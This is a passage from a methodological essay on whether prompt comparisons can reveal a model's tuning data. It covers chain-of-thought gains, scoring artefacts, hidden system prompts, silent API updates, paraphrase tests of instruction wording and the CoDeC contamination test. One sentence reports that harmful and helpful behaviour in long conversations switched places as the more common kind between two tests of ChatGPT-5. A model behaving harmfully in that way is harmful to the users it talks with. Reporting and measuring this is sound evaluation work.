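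A prompt that demands only the answer provides a check, much as the trigger words did for ChatGPT. If accuracy stays the same with this prompt, writing out steps doesn't matter for that model on that task, and a small gain over the bare question isn't evidence about its training. By this test, ChatGPT's small gain is worth interpreting on GSM8K but not on SVAMP, AddSub or SingleEq.

Whether CoT helps should be tested for each dataset, and preferably for the model under test, rather than assumed for a whole category of task. Chen and colleagues discounted ChatGPT's lack of improvement on StrategyQA because CoT doesn't seem to help on commonsense tasks. Sprague and colleagues also class StrategyQA as commonsense, but they found a consistent improvement on it in 10 of their 14 models.

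Reasoning in steps can also make answers worse, even on unfamiliar material. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a few input-output pairs that followed a hidden rule and asked for the output to a new input. Across nine such datasets, direct answers beat chain-of-thought (CoT) answers by 5.1 percentage points. The researchers consider most of these datasets relatively unlike the models' training data, so exposure is an unlikely explanation for CoT's worse results.

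Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest two causes for the drop in accuracy under CoT. The models often guessed the rule wrongly when they had to state it, and the reasoning text separated the solved examples from the answer. To isolate the second effect, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. The second cause doesn't apply directly to the prompts of Chen and colleagues, which contained no solved examples. Still, a drop in accuracy under CoT evidently needn't mean that the instruction was redundant.

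### Ceilings, floors and misread answers

A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Sprague and colleagues measured 97.9% for Llama 3.1 70B with direct answers and 97.5% with CoT. CoT probably doesn't help much on ARC-Easy even without this ceiling, since the much weaker Llama 2 7B had 30 points of room on the same questions and gained only 1.3. A ceiling could matter for ChatGPT on MultiArith, where it scored 91.8% without an instruction, but it can't explain the flat result on GSM8K, where about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

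Harder questions of the same type can reveal a difference between prompts that scores near the maximum would hide. GSM8K-Hard, for example, keeps the GSM8K problems but replaces the numbers with larger ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard, so the harder version leaves plenty of room for prompts to differ. But larger numbers test calculation more than understanding of the problem.

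Very hard questions cause the opposite problem. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, all 14 models scored between 18% and 29% in both conditions. Guessing would give 25%, so we can't infer from the lack of a gain there whether the models write steps.

Errors in reading the answer are more treacherous because they can create a gain or hide one. Researchers usually have a program pick the answer out of the reply, and it may fail more often in one condition than in the other. Sprague and colleagues published the failure rates, which makes it possible to see this happening. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, two models had far larger CoT gains than the rest:

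| Model | Unreadable direct answers | Unreadable CoT answers | CoT gain over direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 0.0% | +10.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 10.7% | 0.7% | +8.6 |
| Other 12 models | 0–5.0% | not compared here | −1.3 to +4.0 |

If the program counted unreadable replies as wrong, as seems likely, most of the gain in the first two rows could be an artifact of the scoring. An investigator who saw only the accuracies might have concluded that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o, but not GPT-4o mini, on science questions with CoT.

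Researchers can check whether unreadable replies explain a difference between prompts by reporting the share of such replies in each condition and reading a sample by hand. It also helps to record where in each reply the answer appears. Sprague and colleagues recorded this position and found that direct answers always began, on average, within the first 60 characters, which confirmed that their baseline had suppressed the reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues report neither the share of unreadable replies nor the position of the answer for ChatGPT.

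### Arithmetic expressions written for a test

The explanations so far all concern the size of the gain and don't explain why ChatGPT would write steps unasked on problems like those in GSM8K. The most serious rival explanation for that behavior is a general habit of writing steps on anything that looks as if it needs them. A model might learn this habit if its developer tuned it on worked solutions to many kinds of problem, or rewarded correct answers in reinforcement learning. FLAN's success on types of task missing from its tuning mix already showed that the effects of tuning can spread in this way.

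The expressions that Yuan and colleagues constructed provide a useful test case. The dataset, called MATH 401, contains Euler's identity and 16 groups of 25 expressions, from sums of one-digit numbers to logarithms. They computed the answers in Python and accepted a reply if its last number was within 0.001 of the correct value. In one comparison, they gave ChatGPT each expression with the prompt "Calculate:" and again with "Let us solve this equation step by step". These are the accuracies in percent:

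| Type of expression | Questions | "Calculate:" | CoT instruction | CoT gain over "Calculate:" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction | 150 | 97 | 94 | −3 |
| Multiplication and division | 100 | 69 | 61 | −8 |
| Powers | 50 | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Expressions with e or π | 25 | 64 | 28 | −36 |
| Long expressions with brackets | 25 | 68 | 64 | −4 |
| Trigonometry | 25 | 44 | 40 | −4 |
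| Logarithms | 25 | 56 | 28 | −28 |
| All, with Euler's identity | 401 | 74 | 66 | −8 |

Yuan and colleagues looked at the replies to find out why the CoT instruction didn't help. With "Calculate:", ChatGPT often wrote out steps for the long expressions and gave the answer directly for the easy ones. In the one long example they print, (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27), ChatGPT worked step by step with both prompts. It got the correct answer, 62,252, with "Calculate:", but made a multiplication error with the CoT instruction and got 62,352.

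The overall loss of 8 points is larger than sampling error would easily explain (the 95% margin is about 6 points if we treat the two runs as independent). But about half of the loss comes from 50 questions, the logarithms and the expressions with e or π, and misread answers may explain that half. Yuan and colleagues also measured the error relative to the size of the correct answer. They capped it at 10 and assigned 10 to replies without a number. With the CoT instruction, this error averaged 5.37 on logarithms and 4.89 on expressions with e or π. Since 28% of the answers in each group were right, the wrong ones must have had an average error of about seven times the correct value.

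Slips in calculation are rarely that large, but a reply with no number, or one where the program picked up the wrong number, would easily produce such errors. Yuan and colleagues mention that ChatGPT's explanations of logarithms could mislead their program, and that ChatGPT sometimes took e for a variable and gave no answer. Without those 50 questions, the gain is about −4 points, which is within sampling error.

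ChatGPT had a CoT gain of roughly zero on MATH 401, and wrote steps unasked, even though OpenAI could hardly have used that dataset. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K. The pattern therefore can't identify a dataset that a model was trained on. Applying their reasoning to MATH 401 would lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that its questions were probably in the training data.

The results also fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' proposal that ChatGPT writes out steps once it recognizes a question as arithmetic. ChatGPT answered easy questions directly, even though a sum like 21 + 97 is plainly arithmetic. The length or difficulty of the question seems to matter more than its subject, though the word "Calculate:" may encourage an answer without steps.

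MATH 401 doesn't rule out other explanations. OpenAI may well have tuned ChatGPT on some kind of arithmetic with worked steps, and the habit of writing steps may have carried over to the new expressions. GSM8K may also have been in the tuning mix, since evidence that fails to identify a dataset doesn't rule it out. The material isn't entirely new to the model, because the shortest expressions surely occur somewhere in its pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how often ChatGPT wrote steps in each group, though they note that it sometimes answered even long expressions directly and was then usually wrong.

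A stronger version of this check would pair each question from the suspected dataset with a newly written one of the same type, length and difficulty. If the model writes steps equally often on both, a general habit explains the result. If it writes them only on the dataset's questions, that would be much better evidence of exposure, and I know of no obvious other explanation if the pairs are well matched.

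### Unasked steps together with a large gain

The proxy can also fail in the other direction, when a model writes steps without being asked and still has a CoT gain. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested three models on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that CAT becomes FDW with a shift of 3. The standard prompt explained the cipher and gave one solved example. The CoT prompt showed the same example decoded letter by letter and asked the model to decode its message the same way.

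GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with the standard prompt and averaged 32% with the CoT prompt. Llama 3.1 405B wrote out reasoning steps even with the standard prompt, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to its training on CoT data. The CoT prompt still raised its scores on all shifts.

By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, the steps Llama 3.1 wrote without being asked would suggest that Meta had tuned it on ciphers with CoT, but its gain from the CoT prompt would suggest that Meta had not. More likely, Llama tended to write steps in general, and the CoT prompt gave it a better decoding method. An instruction like "Let's think step by step" contains no method, so the gain from it might have been smaller. But even that instruction could change which steps a model writes, or how many. An investigator should therefore count the steps a model writes without being asked, instead of inferring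 them from the gain.

The cipher results also show how exposure can affect accuracy *with* CoT. GPT-4's accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, where it should be lowest if a model can count in either direction and takes the shorter way, because that shift then needs the most steps. A shift of 13 is also by far the most common on the web, because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. If exposure raises accuracy both with and without the CoT prompt, the difference between the two could grow, shrink or stay the same.

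GPT-4's accuracy also varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded word was as English text. Two tasks that need the same steps could therefore have very different CoT gains if the answers are common words in one and nonsense strings in the other. Anyone comparing gains across tasks would also have to match the tasks on how probable their answers are.

### System prompts

A provider can put instructions before the customer's prompt without showing them to the customer. If this system prompt told the model to work through math problems step by step, the model would write steps on arithmetic and perhaps not on puzzles, as the training hypothesis also predicts. The difference would then come from the system prompt, which the provider could change without retraining the model.

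The one-sentence calculator message that Yuan and colleagues used stopped ChatGPT's explanations but hardly changed its overall accuracy, which was 74% without the message and 75% with it. The model's weights were presumably the same in both runs, yet an investigator reading the replies would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether it tends to explain its answers. An investigator who compared only the accuracies would have missed the change.

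Investigators can reduce this risk by using the API instead of the chat website, setting a neutral system message, and then trying a few others. Behavior that persists across several system messages is more likely to come from training. Some risk remains because the provider may add text that customers can't see or remove.

### Silent updates

The model behind an API can also change between one run and the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number is prime, with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Their baseline asked only for a yes or no. The CoT gains changed completely in three months:

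| Model | Version | Yes or no only | CoT instruction | CoT gain over yes or no only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March | 59.6 | 84.0 | +24.4 |
| GPT-4 | June | 51.0 | 51.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 50.5 | 49.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 60.4 | 76.2 | +15.8 |

A second task, counting "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits), gave the same pattern. GPT-4's gain fell from 56.6 points to 3.2, while GPT-3.5's rose from −1.6 to 20.6.

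By June, GPT-4 gained almost nothing from a CoT instruction on prime numbers, but its replies suggest that it was ignoring the instruction, not that OpenAI had added prime numbers with CoT to its training since March. With the instruction, its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The June version answered without reasoning whether or not the prompt asked for steps. It nearly always said that the number was composite, which is right half the time on a balanced set.

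GPT-3.5's gain in March was small for a different reason. It did write out steps, but it tended to answer "No" first, so the steps couldn't improve the answer, and they sometimes led to the opposite conclusion. Anyone who read a dozen replies would notice both problems, which the accuracies alone don't reveal.

Updates cause the most trouble when an investigator runs one condition before the change and the other after it, because the difference between versions then looks like a difference between prompts. Alternating the conditions within a single session prevents this. It also helps to use dated model versions and to repeat a fixed set of questions at the start and end. The same version won't always give the same answer to a question, so the investigator needs to know how much disagreement is normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes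 that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they put the same questions to the same version again.

Silent updates have remained a problem since 2023. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one API model name, two months apart. Between the two tests of long conversations, harmful and helpful behavior switched places as the more common kind. A provider can point such a name at a new version without telling anyone, so two runs under the same name may have used different models.

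### Models that reason by default

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought (CoT) before every answer, or at least before every difficult one. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary. A CoT prompt therefore instructs the model to do what it already does, and there may be no baseline without reasoning. Zheng and colleagues left o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of their main comparison because these models "do not support direct answering".

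A reasoning model will write steps on a task whether or not the developer tuned it on that task, so the steps are very weak evidence of tuning. In terms of Bayes' rule, let S be the model writing steps and H be the developer having tuned it on the task. P(S | not H) is nearly 1, so even if P(S | H) is 1, observing S can't raise the odds of H much.

The measurements are consistent with this. Meincke and colleagues found that the instruction improved reasoning models' accuracy only marginally, but their answers took 20–80% longer, so it did change what the models did. On models without built-in reasoning, it also made the answers more variable. An investigator therefore has to detect a smaller difference through more noise. One remedy is to ask each question several times in each condition.

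If an API lets customers switch reasoning off, an investigator can make the old comparison again. But the developer would have trained the model heavily on reasoning of all kinds, so a general habit of working in steps would still be the most likely explanation for steps the prompt didn't ask for.

Comparing a model's direct answers with its chain-of-thought (CoT) answers can still help show whether it recalls an answer or works it out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses forecasting questions from before and after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. CoT lowered performance on the earlier questions and raised it on the later ones. The paper's explanation is that a model answering directly can retrieve an outcome it has memorized, and that writing out reasoning interferes with this retrieval. The interference doesn't affect questions about events after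 the cutoff, because the model has no memorized outcomes for them.

Unlike the ChatGPT study, this design has a negative control. The later questions show what CoT does when the answers cannot have been in the training data, and the contrast between the two groups is the evidence of recall. This evidence still depends on the questions being otherwise similar, and it concerns memorized facts, not a pairing of task and instruction. The contrast is also fragile, since adding CoT made little difference when the prompt told the models to disregard anything after a certain date.

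A negative gain therefore has at least four possible explanations. It may come from recall, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* proposes, from reasoning that hurts performance on unfamiliar patterns, or from misread answers, as probably happened with the logarithms in MATH 401. The instruction may also have been redundant, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Choosing among these explanations requires the raw replies and a suitable control.

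### Rivals and checks

Most of the other explanations are easy to test with black-box access. The general habit is the hardest to rule out, and for ChatGPT on GSM8K it explains the results at least as well as training on that dataset does.

| Rival explanation | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Steps don't help on this kind of task | Add a condition that demands the answer alone, and see whether accuracy falls |
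| General habit of writing steps | Count unasked steps on new questions matched to the dataset's |
| Scores near the ceiling or at chance | Use harder or easier questions of the same type |
| Misread answers | Report unreadable replies for each condition, and read a sample |
| Model ignores the instruction, or answers before reasoning | Record reply length and the position of the answer |
| Hidden system prompt | Set several system messages and see whether the habit survives (a partial check) |
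| Silent update | Use a dated version, alternate the conditions and repeat control questions |
| Reasoning by default | Switch reasoning off if the API allows it; otherwise don't draw the inference |

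## Testing whether a particular instruction wording was seen in tuning

Comparing several wordings of the same CoT instruction can, in principle, separate a general habit of writing steps from training on a particular sentence, which comparing prompts with and without the instruction can't do. "Let's think step by step" and "Work through this one step at a time" make the same request, so a model with a general habit should perform about equally well with both. If it does clearly better with the first, the exact wording matters, and one possible reason is that its tuning mix contained that wording.

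In a wording test, the investigator keeps the task, questions and scoring fixed, and checks whether the model scores higher with the suspected wording than with new wordings, which must mean the same thing. Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think", for example, isn't equivalent to "Let's think step by step" because it leaves out the request for steps, so its lower accuracy is little evidence that the model was familiar with the longer wording.

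### Models with published tuning instructions

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) compared seen and new instruction wordings on T0++ and two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Alpaca, all of which have public tuning instructions. They had 36 graduate students in natural language processing write 319 new instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a subset of BIG-bench. They took the seen wordings from each model's tuning collection, choosing instructions general enough to fit the benchmark tasks.

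These are some of the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Tasks | Seen wordings | New wordings | Advantage of seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-11B | All | 61.4 | 59.2 | +2.2 |
| Flan-T5-11B | MMLU | 53.2 | 52.7 | +0.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | BIG-bench, several classes | 32.1 | 16.4 | +15.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | MMLU | 41.9 | 39.7 | +2.2 |
| T0++ | BIG-bench, yes or no | 66.1 | 54.7 | +11.4 |
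| T0++ | MMLU | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |

All five models did better overall with the seen wordings, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. (The paper's introduction gives a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-11B, which doesn't match the 2.2 in its results.) But the two largest gaps in the table come almost entirely from one dataset each. T0++ scored 99.6% on WinoWhy with seen wordings and 60.9% with new ones, and without WinoWhy its gap on yes-or-no tasks shrinks from 11.4 points to about 2.3. Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on VitaminC, but it did slightly better with the new wordings on the only other dataset in that group.

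Flan-T5-11B did better with the new wordings on 4 of the 14 BIG-bench tasks, so the test is unreliable on a single task even when it is known which wordings were used in tuning.

MMLU showed little difference, probably because the students' instructions for it resembled the ones in the tuning collections. Sun and colleagues checked this by measuring how far apart the wordings were in Flan-T5-11B's internal representations. The average distance from a new wording to the nearest seen one was 19.8 for MMLU and between 25 and 38 for the BIG-bench groups. Distance was only weakly linked to lost accuracy across individual instructions, but a close paraphrase would plausibly benefit from training on the original. A suspected wording that performs only as well as its close paraphrases could therefore still have been in the tuning data.

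Some of the gap could also come from how specific the wordings were, a confound that an investigator should avoid. The seen wordings were generic ("Pick one category for the following text"), while the students wrote their BIG-bench instructions for the specific task. The generic wordings came from other tasks in the tuning collections, so their advantage is evidence about the instruction alone, not about a (task, instruction) pair.

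### Wrong instructions that the model had seen

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how loosely a familiar wording can be tied to its task. They gave Flan-T5-11B seven BIG-bench datasets with six kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | In the tuning mix | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the most similar tuning task | Yes | 60.5 |
| From an unrelated tuning task with the same output format | Yes | 57.4 |
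| Written by the students | No | 56.8 |
| Written by the task's designer | No | 56.4 |
| Irrelevant text | No | 39.3 |
| Most similar instruction, negated | Only without the negation | 30.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on having seen an instruction before, because a wrong instruction it had seen scored higher than a correct one it hadn't. But the lead was only 0.6 points, with a spread of about 2 points between wordings, and the wrong instruction won on only four of the seven datasets. A safer conclusion is that the two did about equally well.

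That is still surprising, but the set-up suggests an explanation. A question followed by a list of options already shows most of what the model has to do. The wrong instruction asked for the right kind of output, and the scoring considered only the listed options, so the model couldn't lose points by doing a different task. The instruction mainly had to get the model to pick an option, and a familiar sentence from the wrong task could do that as well as an unfamiliar one from the right task. The model still used the instruction to some extent, since irrelevant text didn't work as well.

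### Why one paraphrase is not a test

Scores vary widely across new wordings. On Known Unknowns, a BIG-bench task, Flan-T5-11B averaged 84.7% with wordings seen in tuning and 80.6% with new ones, but the scores with new wordings had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten new wordings would beat the seen average, so someone who tried a single paraphrase could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether a wording was seen.

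Trying more paraphrases helps only up to a point. Suppose an investigator has one suspected wording and K new ones, whose accuracies have standard deviation s. If the suspected wording was not in the mix, it is just another wording and varies as much as the rest. The standard error of its lead over the average new wording is then

SE = s√(1 + 1/K).

With s = 8.1 and K = 10, the standard error is 8.5 points. With K = 100, it is still 8.1, so a single wording would need a lead of about 16 points to stand out on this task, however many paraphrases the investigator wrote. With m suspected wordings, the standard error is s√(1/m + 1/K). Thirty suspected wordings and thirty paraphrases would reduce it to 2.1 points, so a lead of 4 points would stand out. Sun and colleagues could average over dozens of seen wordings because the collections are public. An outsider who suspects only "Let's think step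 by step" can't do that and has to look for the lead across many tasks instead.

The investigator can also rank the suspected wording against K paraphrases. If an unseen wording is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, it comes first with probability 1/(K + 1), so reducing that chance to 5% requires at least 19 paraphrases.

A more recent experiment allows a check of the formula on a model that had seen one known wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopping query. One version saw only an instruction called E1 during this tuning and another saw only E10. Choi then tested both with ten equivalent instructions, including E1 and E10. The aim was to measure sensitivity to wording in general, but the accuracies (in percent, averaged over three training runs) also show whether the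 tuned wording stands out:

| Wording in the prompt | Before tuning | After tuning on E1 | After tuning on E10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| E10 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Best of the other eight | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Each version did best with the wording it was tuned on. Its lead over the average of the other nine wordings is clear for E1 (3.9 standard errors by the formula) and borderline for E10 (1.8). This is about the easiest case for the test, because each version was tuned with a single instruction, while a commercial mix contains thousands.

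### Why a wording can win without having been in the mix

Choi's results also show how this test can give a false positive. E1 ranked seventh of ten wordings before tuning, but second in the version tuned on E10. An investigator who suspected E1 and didn't test E10 would have found E1 in first place and wrongly concluded that the model was tuned on it. Likewise, E10 came second in the version tuned on E1, so an investigator who didn't test E1 could have made the same mistake about E10. Perhaps the two wordings are similar, or perhaps tuning on either makes the model better at using both.

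A popular phrase can also work better than its paraphrases for reasons unrelated to instruction tuning. People tend to pass on prompts that work, so a well-known phrase has usually outperformed some alternatives already, unlike newly written paraphrases. The phrase can also appear in pretraining data next to the kind of text it is supposed to elicit. After 2022, many papers and web pages quoted "Let's think step by step" together with a worked solution, and a model pretrained on those pages could respond especially well to the phrase. I know of no experiment that measures how much a phrase's popularity helps, but both mechanisms favor the phrases that investigators are most likely to suspect were used in tuning.

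Many models can also share a preference for a format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two ways of giving 22 models a multiple-choice question. One lists the options and takes the most probable letter, and the other scores each option as a continuation of the text. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with continuations. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a short description, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with continuations. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nature of the tasks. Someone who tested only one of these models might have taken its strong preference for letters on ARC as evidence of its particular tuning mix.

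To check whether tuning explains the suspected phrase's advantage, an investigator can run the same wordings on other models. If the phrase gets better results than the other wordings by as much on models from several developers, it may simply be a good instruction, or all the developers may have used it in tuning. An advantage that appears on only one model is much better evidence that the model was tuned on the phrase.

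Who or what writes the paraphrases can also bias the result. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that having GPT-4o paraphrase benchmark questions did little harm to open-weight models' scores and occasionally improved them. They suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardizing their language, or that models may respond better to model-written text. If this also applies to instructions, model-written paraphrases could score higher than a wording that was in the tuning data, hiding the evidence that it was there.

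### A design with many paraphrases and paired questions

Wordings are best compared on the same questions, because with separate samples an investigator can't tell a good wording from a sample that happened to favor it. Sharing questions removes differences in difficulty, but a wording can still help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh 2026), this interaction between wording and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in four models' results on individual examples. Few wordings were consistently best or worst. The test therefore needs several hundred questions even when the wordings share them.

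A workable procedure looks like this:

1. Write down the suspected wording and at least 19 paraphrases before running anything. Get them from several people, or from models of different developers, and match them to the suspected wording in length, level of detail and answer format.
2. Have two judges who don't see each other's verdicts check every paraphrase, and drop it if either objects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes such a check with two language models as judges, which kept 262 of 285 rewritten prompts.
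3. Add a few well-known phrases that make the same request. If these also beat the paraphrases, popularity is a likely explanation.
4. Run all wordings on the same questions, on several tasks, and on the control models as well as the suspected one.
5. Compare the lead with the spread among the new wordings, using the formula above. To account for the choice of questions, draw new samples of questions with replacement, as Choi did 10,000 times, and recompute every wording's score on the same sample each time.

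The matching in the first step is easy to get wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the same sentences either as a familiar multiple-choice question or as relation extraction, in which the model classifies the relationship between two names. On one dataset, Flan-T5-11B scored 66.8 with the multiple-choice format and 49.8 with relation extraction. The form of the task changed along with the wording, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point gap came from unfamiliar instructions.

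### Instructions that conflict with a habit

An investigator can also look for a trained habit by telling the model to do something else. Chen and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might be overfitted or biased toward the instructions in its tuning. If so, it should have difficulty following a new instruction that conflicts with one of them. For example, an investigator could ask for only the answer on problems where the model usually writes steps, and count how often it writes them anyway. ChatGPT had little such difficulty with Yuan and colleagues' calculator message.

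Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested conflicting instructions on five Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They told the models to choose a wrong option, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the correct number. Their failure rate is the share of questions on which the model still gave the ordinary answer, counting only the questions it got right under the normal instruction. The table gives it in percent, averaged over three wordings of each conflicting instruction:

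| Parameters | Reading questions (RACE-Middle) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The smallest models nearly always gave the ordinary answer on the reading questions, and the largest almost never did. The arithmetic rates for the two smallest models are less reliable, because those models solved fewer than one in ten of the 180 problems under the normal instruction, so each rate is based on only about a dozen problems. A low arithmetic rate also doesn't mean that a model doubled the answer correctly, since any number other than the ordinary answer counts as not failing.

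These results support the prediction for small models, but they also show that a conflict test is a poor detector of training data. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the five models as sharing a post-training recipe and differing mainly in size. If so, the failure rate on the reading questions fell from 98% to 4% across the models with no deliberate change in the recipe. An outsider who tested only the 27-billion-parameter model might conclude that multiple-choice questions played no special role in its tuning, while one who tested only the 2-billion-parameter model would conclude that they did.

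The wording of the conflicting instruction also has a large effect. On financial sentiment, the 9-billion-parameter model's rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so the highest and lowest rates were at least 82 points apart. Sun and colleagues' negated instructions also gave uneven results across datasets. Flan-T5-11B's accuracy fell by at least 11 points on five datasets, as it should if the model obeys the negation, but it hardly fell on language identification and rose slightly on epistemic reasoning.

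A conflict test could still be informative if it compared two sets of questions on the same model. Suppose a model is told to leave out its steps, and does so on newly written word problems but not on matched GSM8K problems. The model's size and general tendency to follow instructions can't explain that difference, because they are the same for both sets. The study of the Qwen3.5 models did not include such a comparison.

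### Weaker signals in newer models

Developers now vary the instructions in their tuning mixes much more than they used to, so no single wording has a large advantage. FLAN already had ten templates per dataset. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) notes that recent instruction datasets often contain extensive paraphrasing by language models. The study also deliberately damaged the tuning instructions by deleting, shuffling and misspelling words, which had only a small effect. On MMLU with all test instructions damaged, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 69.2% after tuning on damaged instructions and 68.9% after tuning on clean ones. Varied wordings probably weaken the signal more than noise does.

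Training on one wording also improves performance with others. In Choi's second task, ranking search results, tuning Qwen3-1.7B on a single instruction raised its average score over ten other wordings from 0.37 to 0.52 and reduced the spread between their scores by 71%. A wording test can therefore show little difference even when a developer has tuned the model heavily on one sentence.

Larger models may start out less sensitive to wording, though this trend isn't universal. Before tuning, the standard deviation across wordings in Choi's ranking task was 0.091 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But Sadrieh cites measurements on the older Llama 2 chat models in which the spread was slightly larger at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Sun and colleagues found that the gap between seen and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew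 to 11 billion parameters.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in older studies may come from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt and scored the answers in two ways. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across prompts was 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.5 points when another language model judged the replies. The first method may miss a correct answer because of how the model words it.

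Sun and colleagues also chose the most probable option, so the same problem could have inflated their gaps, although they report that exact text matching gave the same accuracy in most cases. The error can also go the other way. On Choi's shopping task, tuning increased the spread between wordings when the model wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Someone with black-box access has to work from written replies, and should probably expect smaller differences than Sun and colleagues found.

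A stable average can hide changes in individual answers, however. When people checked a sample of the replies for Hua and colleagues, the verdict (right or wrong) varied across the twelve prompts on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA. Many of these gains and losses cancel out in the total score, which is what a wording test usually measures.

Commercial models differ in how sensitive they are to paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell under the most harmful of several kinds of paraphrase, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. They paraphrased the questions, not the instructions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much scores would vary in a test of instruction wording. But if instructions behave similarly, a one- or two-point lead for one wording would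 be hard to detect on GPT-5 and could be meaningful on Claude.

The test probably works best on narrowly tuned models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested robot-control models on paraphrased commands without further training on the paraphrases. Success rates ranged from 51% to 82%, which the paper interprets as a difference in how strongly each model depends on the wording of its training instructions.

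## Comparing outputs with and without added context

The prompt comparisons so far measure how well a model answers questions. An investigator can also measure how well a model predicts text from a dataset, with and without other text from the same dataset placed before it. The added text usually helps if the model hasn't seen the dataset, because it shows the dataset's style, vocabulary and format. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the added text tends to disrupt its recall of the exact wording.

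In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) give an example from Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose public training data don't include GSM8K. They put a GSM8K problem about ticket prices before one about class size, and most tokens of the second problem became more probable. When they did the same with two physics abstracts from Pythia's training data, nearly all the tokens of the second abstract became less probable, although the first was on a related topic.

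### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues turned this observation into a test called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which has four steps:

1. Take a text x from the suspected dataset and compute the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen text from the dataset in front of x, and compute the average for the tokens of x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
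4. Repeat this for every text. The dataset's score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative.

A score of 90% means that the added text made nine out of ten texts less predictable, not that there is a 90% probability that the dataset was in the training data. The test requires gray-box access because the investigator needs the probabilities of the tokens in x.

Zawalski and colleagues ran CoDeC on 13 models with public training data to find out how well its scores separate seen datasets from unseen ones. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. If three seen datasets score 95, 90 and 55, and two unseen ones score 60 and 20, the seen dataset scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation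 gives 1. CoDeC reached 0.999, while a simpler test based on how probable the text is without any context reached 0.757.

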